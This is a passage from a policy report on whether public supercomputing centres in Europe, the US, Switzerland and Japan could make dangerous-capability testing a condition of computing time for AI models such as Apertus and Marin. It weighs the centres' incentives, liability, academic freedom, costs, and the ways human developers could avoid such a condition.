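American public computing has no equivalent of EuroHPC's board. The National Science Foundation can attach terms to the time it grants through the NAIRR pilot, but it would need its partners' cooperation to collect records or block a transfer of weights. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) counts 26 corporate and nonprofit partners, including companies that donate cloud credits.

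The Department of Energy is better placed to require testing. It owns the supercomputers at Oak Ridge and Argonne, gives researchers time on them through its INCITE programme, and runs laboratories that work on nuclear weapons and biological threats. It could write a testing condition, apply it on its own machines and find many of the testers among its staff. The condition would cover projects like Argonne's GenSLMs gene models.

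California's public computer, CalCompute, is still a plan. Nagar and Eaves noted in August 2025 that the state bill behind it, SB 53, only set up a commission to study the idea. The bill became law that September and asks a consortium to recommend by January 2027 how to run CalCompute and choose its users and projects. The consortium could therefore propose a testing requirement before anyone receives an allocation. New York's Empire AI is already open to the state's leading universities and could add a testing requirement to its terms.

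State laws on frontier AI will rarely apply to academic models. SB 53 applies to developers who use more than 10^26 FLOP, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, went further and exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. The exemption currently makes little practical difference. Nagar and Eaves put the NAIRR pilot's total computing power at about 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second. Even a team that had all of it and achieved a third of that speed would need about two and a half years to train a 10^26 FLOP model.

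Congress may yet make these arrangements less important. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), members have made three proposals, each of which would create a federal regulator able to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. None is law, and their effect on universities would depend on how the regulator defined an advanced model.

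Switzerland could impose a testing condition without new legislation. ETH Zurich runs CSCS and could change the centre's user rules itself. The federal government could also press for a testing condition through the strategic objectives it sets for the federal institutes of technology. In February 2025, the government decided not to copy the EU's AI Act and asked instead for a narrower bill to implement the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

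However, the EU law also applies to foreign developers, including Swiss ones, who put models on the EU market. Training the larger Apertus 1.5 model on another 6.8 trillion tokens would take it past 10^25 FLOP, and the Apertus team would then have to test for systemic risks and appoint a representative in the EU. The next version could easily pass that threshold. CSCS could use the AI Act's list of duties as a draft for its own terms.

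A Japanese law governs the sharing of large public research facilities, including Fugaku. The science minister sets the basic policy under this law, and RIST applies it when selecting projects. If the minister added testing to the policy, RIST could ask applicants about it and RIKEN could carry out the checks on Fugaku. Japan's 2025 general AI law promotes research and use, and has no penalties for developers who release a dangerous model.

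## Whether the centres would be willing

A centre with the power to require tests may see little reason to use it. Centres depend on public funding, and they win more of it by showing that their machines are busy and that researchers publish good work with them. Requiring tests would help with neither, and it could turn a centre's best-known project into an embarrassment.

### What centres are rewarded for

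CSCS's *An engine for innovation and cutting-edge research in Switzerland* (2026) describes the centre's main task as providing scientists with computing infrastructure and the skills to support their research. Other bodies report their success in similar terms. The figures below come from EuroHPC JU's *Five Years of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2025), NAISS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and GENCI's *Annual Report* for 2025. They are in different units, so the rows aren't comparable.

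| Body and period | Computing time | Projects | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC, five years to 2025 | More than 145 million node-hours awarded | 2,334 | Places among the world's ten fastest supercomputers, journal articles, prizes |
| NAISS, 2025 | About 82 million core-hours provided | 3,352 | At least 1,447 scientific papers |
| GENCI, 2025 | 171 million GPU-hours requested | 2,489 | More than 6,000 active users |

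Numbers like these help when budgets come up for renewal. In autumn 2025, NAISS asked the Swedish Research Council for long-term funding for 2027 to 2030. In GENCI's report, a director of the French research organisation CNRS writes that Jean Zay's oldest parts need replacing while budgets are highly uncertain. In *Strong growth and new milestones in 2025 set the course ahead* (2026), Norway's national provider, Sigma2, welcomed its first appearance in the national budget as a sign of recognition. In Britain, people Davies and Vipra interviewed complained of having to argue for each new national computer from scratch. A centre in that position won't want to tell its funder that it used millions of GPU-hours on a model nobody is allowed to download.

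National and European independence in AI has become another measure of success. GENCI was still considering strategic allocations in late 2024 and now offers them. They provide hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours over two or three months to projects that could strengthen French sovereignty. GENCI has tested them on six projects, one of which trained three language models with between 1 and 15 billion parameters. Officials who had chosen a model as a national asset would find it awkward to hold it back.

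But the same ambition gives centres a reason to test, because a government that wants its own AI model presumably also wants to know what it can do. The Swiss canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents, according to CSCS, and the project's leaders present it as a model that organisations can trust.

EuroHPC JU's review, CSCS's description of its mandate, and the parts of GENCI's report about AI and access to its machines don't mention tests for dangerous capabilities. ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS also didn't mention such tests when they announced Apertus 1.5, although the team had already given the model to two federal bodies for evaluation. These omissions are weak evidence that the centres oppose testing, because centres write these documents largely for their funders, who may not have asked about it.

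### What testing would cost a centre

The computing would be cheap, and the staff need not cost much either. According to its *Finance & Resources Extract 2025*, CSCS has 140 employees and spent CHF 21.8 million on personnel in 2025. That is about CHF 156,000 per employee. Two more people could screen applications, hire testers and manage the reports, and at that rate they would add half a per cent to CSCS's total spending.

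Centres would have more trouble finding people who could question a tester's conclusions. CSCS lists technical, administrative and scientific backgrounds among its employees, but not weapons or security expertise. Centres that hire AI specialists usually want them to help users. CNRS strengthened its AI engineering team in 2025 to support projects on Jean Zay, and NAISS wants to spend new money mainly on user support. A testing coordinator would compete with user support staff for those posts.

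Centres may also fear losing users to machines with less demanding terms. In France, losing some would hardly affect how busy the machines are. GENCI's report puts demand for Jean Zay at two to five times its capacity, with the figure varying by contributor, so another team would quickly take the place of one that left. Losing a flagship language model would hurt more, because the centre would lose prestige that another team on the waiting list couldn't replace.

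Swiss universities may be easier to deter. The Swiss Science Council's *synergise.strategise.realise* (2026) reports that concerns about privacy, data protection, sovereignty and costs already lead institutions to prefer in-house computing. A centre that asked to see every training dataset would give them another reason to do so. It should ask only the teams whose projects trigger the condition. The rule would then not affect most of its users, since physics, chemistry, materials and environmental science took up more than four-fifths of the time in CSCS's main research programme in 2025.

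### Judging a model the host helped to build

CSCS would have a conflict of interest if it decided whether Apertus was safe to release, because the model belongs to ETH Zurich and EPFL. ETH Zurich owns and operates CSCS and provided CHF 29.3 million of its CHF 65.6 million income in 2025. Another CHF 23 million came from the board that oversees both institutes. The two institutes are also the largest users of CSCS, with 49 per cent of the time in its main research programme.

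A good deal of pride is also at stake. The editorial in EPFL's *Annual Report 2025* describes Apertus as the initiative that best represents the university's work. Xu and colleagues list CSCS's director, Thomas Schulthess, as an adviser on Apertus 1.5 and credit 15 other people from the centre.

Under the Apertus team's procedure for deciding on a release, the safety and security lead makes a recommendation, which accompanies a full report on the manual tests. Xu and colleagues, who describe the procedure, don't say who makes the final decision.

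Some results called for judgement. The new models warned users about harmful health advice in the larger languages tested, but not consistently in Serbian. The team decided not to block the release, partly because the models did better than other common open-weight models. The decision may well have been right, but the people who made it had spent months building the models.

The team also let outsiders test Apertus 1.5 before release. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, examined its hacking ability. Spiez Laboratory, the federal institute for nuclear, biological and chemical protection, got access to test for weapons risks. The Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the defence procurement agency armasuisse, got access to assess the overall risk. These organisations have much less at stake in the model's success than CSCS does.

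Still, the developers invited the testers, and the section on manual tests gives Orange Cyberdefense's findings but not those of the two federal bodies. CSCS could fairly easily turn this arrangement into a proper check. The testers would send their reports to the team and to a federal office outside the two institutes at the same time, and the team would wait for that office's answer. One candidate is the Federal Office for Civil Protection, which runs Spiez Laboratory.

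GENCI has a milder version of the problem. It doesn't build the models, but it chooses projects for strategic allocations because of their value to France, and would then have to judge whether those projects' models had passed. It could let somebody else make that judgement.

### What a centre would be liable for

A cautious lawyer might advise a centre not to ask what a model can do. Courts in many countries decide negligence partly by whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, and if the centre had received a bad report about the model, a victim's lawyers could ask why it did nothing.

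The law is unsettled on whether a centre would be held responsible for an attack that used somebody else's published model. The centre supplies the processors, but the harm also depends on what the developer, the website that hosts the weights and the attacker do afterwards. CSCS is more exposed to liability than a centre that only supplies processors, because it released Apertus 1.5 jointly with the two institutes.

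Winkler writes in *Apertus tested* that people who downloaded the first Apertus had to agree not to hold the institutions liable for damages. That agreement wouldn't stop a claim from a hospital whose network one of those people had attacked, because the hospital wasn't a party to it.

The EU's revised product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product but exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A free university model has a good chance of qualifying for this exemption, and a better chance than an open model that a company has built a business around.

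A centre can reduce the risk by deciding in advance what it will do with a bad report. It could promise to send the report to a named public authority within two days and not to help with the release until the authority replies. Its staff would then follow a rule instead of having to judge for themselves how dangerous the model was. CSC's duty to report suspected export control breaches works in a similar way. The funder could also agree to pay any claims arising from the centre's part in the process.

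Not screening models may also become legally riskier for centres. If most centres screened large models and the test took a few hundred GPU-hours, a court might see a centre that skipped it as careless.

### Academic freedom and equal treatment

The Swiss constitution and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights both protect academic freedom. Researchers could object that a testing condition lets officials decide which results they may publish. They might also worry that a rule written for weapons would be extended to other subjects once the procedure existed.

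One reply is that the centre is attaching a condition to free computing time, as it already does when it restricts that time to an approved purpose. The team can still study the subject and publish on it. Universities also require approval for experiments on people, animals and dangerous pathogens, and most scientists accept this. But these replies are less convincing when a team can't afford to train its model anywhere else, because the condition then works almost like a ban.

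The objection becomes much stronger if a tester can block a model on broad grounds. Besides weapons and hacking, the Apertus team checked whether version 1.5 repeated false political narratives, took sides over disputed territories or defamed private individuals. Developers are right to care about these things, but a ministry that could block a university's model because of what it said about a border would have the power to censor. The condition should therefore let a tester block a model only if it could help with mass-casualty weapons or serious cyberattacks, or could cause severe harm by itself. A team whose model is blocked should receive written reasons and be able to appeal to scientists who don't work for the government.

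Unequal treatment is already a concern in Switzerland. CSCS allocates time through open peer review, but the Swiss Science Council reports a perception that the Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind Apertus, benefits the federal institutes more than the country as a whole. If federal laboratories tested Apertus while a team from Bern had to find and pay its own tester, the condition would add to that concern. CSCS should pay for the tests and apply the same threshold to the models it helps to build.

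A similar issue arises with companies in France, where 14 per cent of applications to GENCI come from industry, many of them from start-ups. A small company may have to launch its product before its money runs out, so a six-week wait for the tester could harm it more than it would harm a university.

### The dispute over weak models

Bas and Acelas (2024) argued in *Compute for Good* that EuroHPC's machines were unlikely to help European companies train frontier models. Technology companies had much larger clusters, and no single user was likely to get a big enough share of machines meant to serve many people. If they were right, a testing condition would mostly apply to models that anyone looking for help with a weapon would ignore.

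Xu and colleagues make a narrower version of this argument. Their weapons test again assumed an attacker working at home, and they reasoned that the equipment and materials needed for biological and nuclear weapons ruled those out. They wrote that tests for such weapons matter for frontier models but aren't a primary concern for a "medium-sized open-weight model" like Apertus. In its announcement, CSCS called Apertus one of the world's largest fully open language models. Both descriptions are accurate, because few developers publish all the data and code that a fully open model requires, but a team can easily choose the comparison that suits it.

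The best support for the Apertus team's position is a test by Orange Cyberdefense, which found that Apertus 1.5 was of limited use to attackers and performed well below other common open-weight models. The model also failed too often to produce output in the exact format that automated attacks need. This is good evidence that Apertus adds little to the danger from hackers, and nobody would have it without the test. There is less evidence on biology. The larger model correctly answered 56.9 per cent of the hazardous-knowledge questions in WMDP, well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. That result isn't reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the model could help an attacker.

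It is also harder for a funder to argue that models trained on public machines are too weak to need testing when it has promised strong ones. EuroHPC made that promise by supporting the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, so it can't easily use this argument to excuse the winner from testing.

#### Restraint and tiered checks

NTIA's *Recommendations*, published in 2024 by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, made the official American case for not yet restricting open model weights. The agency found too little evidence about their marginal risks, the danger they add to what people can already do. It warned that a ban would also stop researchers and officials from learning about the technology. It wanted the government to collect evidence, set thresholds for particular risks and act if a model crossed them.

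This is a fair argument against withholding weights without good evidence, but not against testing. NTIA asked the government to define which models should be tested before developers release their weights, and to publish the results as far as possible.

NTIA's reasoning suggests that academic language models should be a low priority for testing. It treated the leading closed models as the best guide to what open models would soon be able to do, and a model like Apertus reveals little about that. But NTIA also observed that some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters, far fewer than the official definition of a risky model required, so its reasoning doesn't justify making small biological models a low priority too.

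American policy has since moved both away from and towards restricting AI models. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the report in January 2025, and *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) says the US government now sees advanced open-weight models as having geostrategic value. But the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that officials will restrict a model whose capabilities alarm them.

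In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and two colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argue for tiered checks, with stricter conditions for more capable models. They say that developers should open advanced models only when credible evidence shows that they can manage the risks. They also say that organisations that provide money and infrastructure have a part to play, which would include public supercomputing centres.

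The main disagreement is over the burden of proof. NTIA puts it on whoever wants to restrict a model, while Özcan and colleagues put it on whoever wants to release an advanced one. This makes little difference for Apertus, because a short screening test would satisfy both. It would matter if test results were unclear for a public model close to the best open-weight ones. NTIA's approach would then favour release, while the tiered approach of Özcan and colleagues would keep the weights private until there was better evidence.

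Tiered checks suit a public centre better, since it can't recall a model and has a duty to the taxpayers who would live with the consequences. But the lower tiers must demand little work. Davies and Vipra suggest that access conditions could include safety testing, with advice from regulators and standards bodies, but warn against requirements restrictive enough to deter valuable research. If every project had to prove it was harmless, most of the effort would go into paperwork for models that nobody worries about.

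### What could change a centre's mind

An instruction from its funder or owner would be the most direct way to get a centre to test models. Davies and Vipra note that funders, universities and regulators control many of the ways to attach conditions to public computing. For example, the Swedish Research Council could ask for testing as part of NAISS's new funding. A centre that acts on an instruction can also tell unhappy users that it had no choice.

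The timing is convenient at GENCI too. Mickaël Krajecki, who recently chaired its committee on AI proposals, became its chief executive in February 2026 and is preparing a new strategic plan. GENCI's report also describes the selection process for strategic allocations as unfinished, so a testing step would be easier to add now than after teams have got used to the process.

A legal duty would make the centres' willingness irrelevant for any model it covered. A centre carrying out that duty would also be easier to defend against liability claims than one that had invented its own standard.

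A serious incident would probably change minds faster than either. Özcan and colleagues argue that a single major misuse could turn public opinion against open models altogether, so centres that value openness have a selfish reason to act early. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. Rules written in the weeks after such an incident would probably be broader than those centres could write now, and might do more damage to research.

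A ready-made test would remove the excuse that centres lack the expertise. Switzerland is closest to having one, since Spiez Laboratory has already had access to an Apertus model and could agree to similar access for every large model trained on Alps. For EuroHPC, Bas and Acelas proposed giving the EU's AI Office its own computing time to evaluate frontier systems. The AI Office could use some of that time to test public models on the machines that trained them.

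Common terms would address the centres' fear of losing users. EuroHPC is building a platform that will give each user a single identity and uniform access across its machines (Wood, 2025, *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*). If EuroHPC put a testing clause into the terms for that platform, a team couldn't avoid it by moving from LUMI to Leonardo, and neither host would lose projects to the other. Alps and Isambard-AI aren't EuroHPC machines, so CSCS and the University of Bristol would have to adopt the same clause themselves.

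## How developers could avoid the requirement

Even if EuroHPC, CSCS and the University of Bristol all adopted the same testing clause, a team could legally train its model elsewhere, because the clause binds only people who accept the free computing time. Complying would take about 700 GPU-hours for the basic tests and a few weeks of waiting, while leaving would mean finding a replacement for the public machine.

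### The price of leaving

The obvious replacement for a public centre is a commercial cloud. The main run for the larger Apertus model took about 6 million GPU-hours on GH200 processors. Many clouds rent out Nvidia's H100, which belongs to the same generation.

H100 rental prices vary widely. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists rates from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour, and $5.97 for processors reserved in advance from Amazon. Narahari, in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, puts the market median at about $3.39. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, gives a November median of $1.60, but for a group that includes older and weaker processors.

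| Training | GPU-hours | At $1.60 | At $3.39 | At $5.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Apertus model, 90-day reservation | 8.8 million | $14 million | $30 million | $53 million |
| Larger Apertus model, main run only | 6 million | $10 million | $20 million | $36 million |
| BLOOM's training compute | 270,000 | $430,000 | $920,000 | $1.6 million |
| 10^23 FLOP | 70,000 | $110,000 | $240,000 | $420,000 |
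| 10^22 FLOP | 7,000 | $11,000 | $24,000 | $42,000 |

The last three rows assume 40 per cent of peak speed. The table includes the first row because the 6 million hours leave out failures and downtime, and a customer pays for reserved processors even when they are idle. Reserving 4,096 processors for 90 days, which Hernández-Cano and colleagues considered realistic, comes to 8.8 million GPU-hours.

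Replacing Alps would therefore cost an estimated $20 million to $30 million, about what CSCS spends on staff in a year. A big customer might negotiate the price down to the $2 to $3 an hour assumed earlier, but might also struggle to find 4,096 processors in one place. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported earlier in 2026 that H100 rental prices had risen 40 per cent as demand for AI services surged.

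A team that leaves also loses the help of the centre's engineers. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how CSCS staff rewrote one unusual component of Apertus, making it about 20 per cent faster, and gave the team extra processors to meet its deadlines. But a team at a public centre has to share the machine, whereas a cloud customer with a reservation wouldn't have to make way for other users. During work on Apertus 1.5, another project needed all of Alps for about two weeks, so Xu and colleagues could train only at night and at weekends.

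### Who could pay

Very few university groups could raise $20 million for one model. The European Research Council's Advanced Grants, among the largest available to individual researchers in Europe, are normally worth up to €2.5 million over five years. A researcher who spent an entire grant on processors could pay for less than a sixth of the main Apertus run.

Even rich universities own little hardware by this standard. Stanford's Marlowe supercomputer has 248 H100s, which more than 190 research groups share. Even if one project had Marlowe to itself, it would need nearly three years to use 6 million GPU-hours. For projects of this size, public centres have strong influence over academics, almost all of it from the subsidy they provide.

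The checkpoint is much weaker for smaller models. In May 2026, Stanford was due to give one team 192 of Marlowe's processors for 30 days to train PSI-32B, a model that learns to predict how the physical world behaves, according to Stanford's *First Hero Run Scheduled* (2026). The team reached 45 per cent of peak speed in an earlier trial. At that rate, the full run would use about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice the screening threshold proposed earlier, and would not need a national centre.

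Other teams could rent 70,000 GPU-hours with an ordinary grant. Waiting six weeks for a tester might cost them nearly as much, since ten people at CSCS's average staff cost come to about CHF 180,000 over that time, although they would presumably have other work to do. A busy team training a model with around 10^23 FLOP might therefore reasonably decide to pay for its own processors. At the scale of Apertus, leaving the public centre would make financial sense only for a team that had a generous backer or expected to fail the test.

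Companies can leave more easily. For Domyn, which leads the EUROPA project, $20 million would be less than 2 per cent of the money it has raised. Domyn could also buy time on a European gigafactory from the private owners, outside EuroHPC's access conditions.

### Donated hardware

Some academics get a replacement free from a company or foundation. David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin, a project to build fully open models, at Stanford in 2024. Its 32-billion-parameter model was trained on 6.4 trillion tokens, which works out to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times BLOOM's total. Google provided its AI processors, called TPUs, free of charge.

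The Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) says that on most days one person kept the run going while working mainly on other things. So a large staff like CSCS's isn't essential if the hardware is reliable and the software is good. Google's programme also supports other academic groups. Cambrian's *Lessons from Two Years of TPU Training in Academia* says the programme made possible projects that students could not otherwise have attempted.

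Marin warns in the documentation for its 32-billion-parameter model that it "has not undergone safety tuning or evaluation". Google's donation evidently didn't prevent the team from releasing it in that state. Tilde trained TildeOpen on LUMI, a public supercomputer, and released it with a similar warning, so using public hardware didn't guarantee more safety work either.

Marin has since moved to Open Athena, a nonprofit, and to much larger models. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a gift of computing time from the foundation of Lori Huang and Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) reports that the team had to move all its software from Google's processors to Nvidia's, on CoreWeave, a commercial cloud. The model finished its main training on 5 November, according to Dial's *Architecture Decisions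 for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026).

The new model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters on each token. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, puts the model's planned compute at about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, on 11 Nvidia systems with 72 processors each. The run lasted around 80 days, or 1.5 million GPU-hours. At Sarı's median of $5.45 an hour for the newest processors, that would have cost about $8 million. The same cost per operation would put Apertus at a little over $20 million, which agrees with the middle column of the table.

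Marin wasn't trying to escape a testing rule, and Open Athena's announcement doesn't mention tests for dangerous capabilities. A donor could ask for them, but donors have their own interests. Nvidia, for example, sells processors to people who run open models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, says Nvidia helped lead a successful campaign to defend such models, and that this partly explains why the US government's voluntary safety reviews apparently exclude them. Nvidia's chief executive would be unlikely to insist on a clause that could keep an open model private.

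Gifts on this scale are rare, however, and donors choose who gets them, so a team that needs several million GPU-hours by a set date can't plan on receiving one.

### Moving to another centre

Developers who move from one public supercomputer to another still get free computing. The protein-design project that ran on five supercomputers showed that researchers can move demanding software between centres.

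Moving to another machine mostly takes time, because the team has to apply again and may need a partner in an eligible country. IT4Innovations lists only two deadlines in 2026 for EuroHPC's largest awards, 4 May and 19 October, so a team that left Alps in November would have missed both. The new machine may also be slower for the team's purpose, as LUMI seems to have been for Tilde.

Heim and colleagues warned that their plan for commercial clouds would work only if many countries adopted it, because developers could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. Public centres are a little better protected because they choose their users and often have waiting lists, so a team can't pay to skip the queue.

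### Dividing up the work

A team could stay at a public centre and split one model's training over several allocations, each too small to trigger a test. This is technically easy. Coles and colleagues describe scripts that saved a copy of Apertus just before each job ran out of time, so the next job could continue without losing progress. Marin's team moved its 32-billion-parameter model between two generations of Google's processors and changed the model's design partway through training.

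If the threshold of 10^23 FLOP applied to each allocation separately, four principal investigators could combine their allocations to train a model the size of BLOOM without any of them having to test it. Training Apertus this way would take more than 60 allocations, which an allocator would easily notice.

The rule proposed earlier for starting weights would stop a team from simply splitting a training run between investigators. The second investigator would start with a model already trained with nearly 10^23 FLOP and add far more than 10^22, so the project would need screening. To stay under both limits, the team would have to divide the rest of the training into about 30 pieces. Even that would fail if the centre added up all the training since the last test. An investigator could still lie about where the weights came from, but that would breach the terms.

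EuroHPC would need to apply the rule to every access route, because it has separate routes for researchers and start-ups, and a professor with a company could apply through both.

Developers can also spread training over machines with different owners. In 2024 the US start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on processors from 30 providers across three continents. The machines worked separately for 100 steps at a time before exchanging results, because constant communication over the internet would have been too slow. No single provider could have controlled the run by withdrawing its processors. But training the model on 1 trillion tokens took only about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the Apertus total. A year later, Prime Intellect used a single cluster of 512 processors for a much bigger project, which suggests that spreading the work is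 a poor choice for anyone who can get one large machine.

### Starting from a company's model

Developers could avoid the requirement more cheaply by further training an existing model, as that later project, INTELLECT-3, did. Prime Intellect started with an open-weight model from Z.ai and trained it for about two more months, using some 740,000 GPU-hours. Z.ai had already paid for the main run. The smaller Apertus 1.5 model is a more modest example. At the speed Xu and colleagues report, its 4 trillion extra tokens would have taken about 200,000 GPU-hours, worth roughly $700,000.

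Many teams need far less compute. At 10^22 FLOP of new training, the level at which a centre would start asking questions, renting the processors costs $11,000 to $42,000. Marlowe could do the work in a little over a day. A public centre has almost no financial leverage over such a team, even if the team starts from a model much more capable than Apertus.

Reinforcement learning also makes the computation in these projects harder to measure. Much of it goes into having the model attempt tasks, but the usual estimate counts only the tokens used to adjust the parameters, so it misses most of that computation. A centre should therefore count the GPU-hours spent on later training as well as the estimated FLOP.

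How much this loophole matters depends on what the team adds to the original model. If it uses public data and familiar methods, an attacker could make the same changes, so testing the academic version would prevent very little. But a team with rare laboratory data, or unusual skill at teaching models to hack, could produce something that nobody could otherwise download.

### Closing the gaps

If all of EuroHPC's hosts adopted the same terms, teams could not avoid the testing clause by moving between them, but they could still avoid it by using a campus machine, a commercial cloud or computing time donated by Google.

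EuroHPC could go further and count all the compute that goes into a model, wherever the team uses it. Hosts could compare their own records of a project fairly easily. They would have to rely on the team's figures for work done elsewhere, but they could check them. The parameter count from the model's weights and the token count from its training logs are enough for the usual estimate of training compute. A team that declared 10^23 FLOP for a model like Marin's 32-billion-parameter one would understate its compute by a factor of 12.

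The strongest remedy is to attach the testing condition to the project instead of the machine. The team would promise to have the finished model tested before release, even if it completed the training on rented processors. This would cover a team that uses the public supercomputer for the stage that needs the most computing and leaves before the test, and a team that brings in a company's weights for a short final stage of training.

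The requirement should apply only above a minimum allocation of computing time. Converting the whole Apertus dataset into tokens took about 60 node-hours, or 240 GPU-hours, once the team had found the right settings. A company that used a public machine only for that kind of preparation shouldn't have to submit its entire model. A threshold of 7,000 GPU-hours would be a reasonable starting point, with a lower one for models trained on data about dangerous viruses.

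Funders can set project conditions more easily than hosts can, because they often pay for salaries and hardware too. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) describes a $152 million award from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia to build infrastructure for open models. Ai2 runs the new hardware itself, so no public centre could impose a testing rule on it, but the foundation could have made testing a condition of the award. The US Energy Department's Genesis Mission is accepting partners for its open-model work and already lists the company Arcee AI. A partnership agreement could require testing even if the company did most of the training on its own machines.

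A project condition still wouldn't bind people outside the project who download a published checkpoint, or a team that never takes public money. It also makes public computing time less attractive. If accepting 7,000 free GPU-hours obliges a team to test the whole model, some teams will spend $24,000 to avoid it. Centres could make this less likely by paying for the tests and giving quick answers.

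### How much of the risk a centre could reach

Companies make the open-weight models that testers worry about most, including the two Chinese models in AISI's hacking study. MacCarthy lists Meta and start-ups such as Reflection AI as the relevant American developers. A testing requirement at LUMI, Jean Zay or Alps would not affect any of these companies.

For general-purpose models, a testing condition would therefore cover close to none of the current risk from open weights. Nobody has the data to give a precise percentage, but even generous guesses produce a small one. Suppose that one in ten dangerous open-weight releases came from a public centre, which is far more than today. If four-fifths of those teams stayed despite the condition, and the tests stopped half of their dangerous models, the policy would prevent 4 per cent of the releases:

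0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04

The first of those numbers could rise. Marin's Snowball, released in October 2026, has 67 billion parameters and uses about 2 billion of them per token. Training it on 10 trillion tokens took roughly 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) places it level with OpenAI's gpt-oss and nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. A small nonprofit lab can evidently get fairly close to those models with modest compute. EUROPA's model, due in 2027, will have much more compute and is the most likely of the planned public projects to matter for general-purpose risk.

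Laws that apply to developers, or to the websites that distribute weights, can cover more models than a condition on free computing time. MacCarthy argues that a US ban on dangerous open models could work through platforms such as Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, even if determined people still found copies. Such a ban would cover both company and university models, but it would be much more intrusive than the condition, and copies would often have spread before anyone enforced it.

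Leaving public centres is cheapest in specialised biology, where a centre might hold the only model of its kind. Open Athena says that MarinDNA, a genome model with 1 billion parameters, is competitive with the largest Evo 2 model despite using about 1/1,980 of the training compute. That Evo 2 model took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so MarinDNA needed around 10^21, or some 800 GPU-hours on an H100. Anyone could rent that for less than $5,000. MarinDNA may be harmless, but that price would hardly deter a team that wanted to train a similar model on human viruses.

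#### What the public would lose if projects left

Outsiders may still be able to follow a project that leaves public machines. Marin publishes its code, data recipe and training curves during a run, so outsiders can follow it more closely than most projects on public machines. But they can only watch, while the host of a public machine can ask questions before training starts, arrange for a tester to see the weights in private, and withhold computing time.

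Xu and colleagues gave outside evaluators versions of Apertus 1.5 with the refusals removed, though no testing condition required it, and they could have done the same using a commercial cloud. If the Apertus team left Alps, the main loss would be CSCS's ability to require such tests if a later team was less careful.

That loss would be serious for a model on the scale of EUROPA's, but a project that size has the most to lose by leaving. Smaller teams can leave easily, and for most of their language models the public would lose little more than a usage record. Small genome projects are the exception, because a biologist who moves to a rented machine to avoid six weeks of paperwork may never have to tell anyone which viruses are in the training data. The questions about training data proposed earlier would drive away fewer of these projects if a specialist replied within days and required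 the full test only for the rare project whose answers were worrying.
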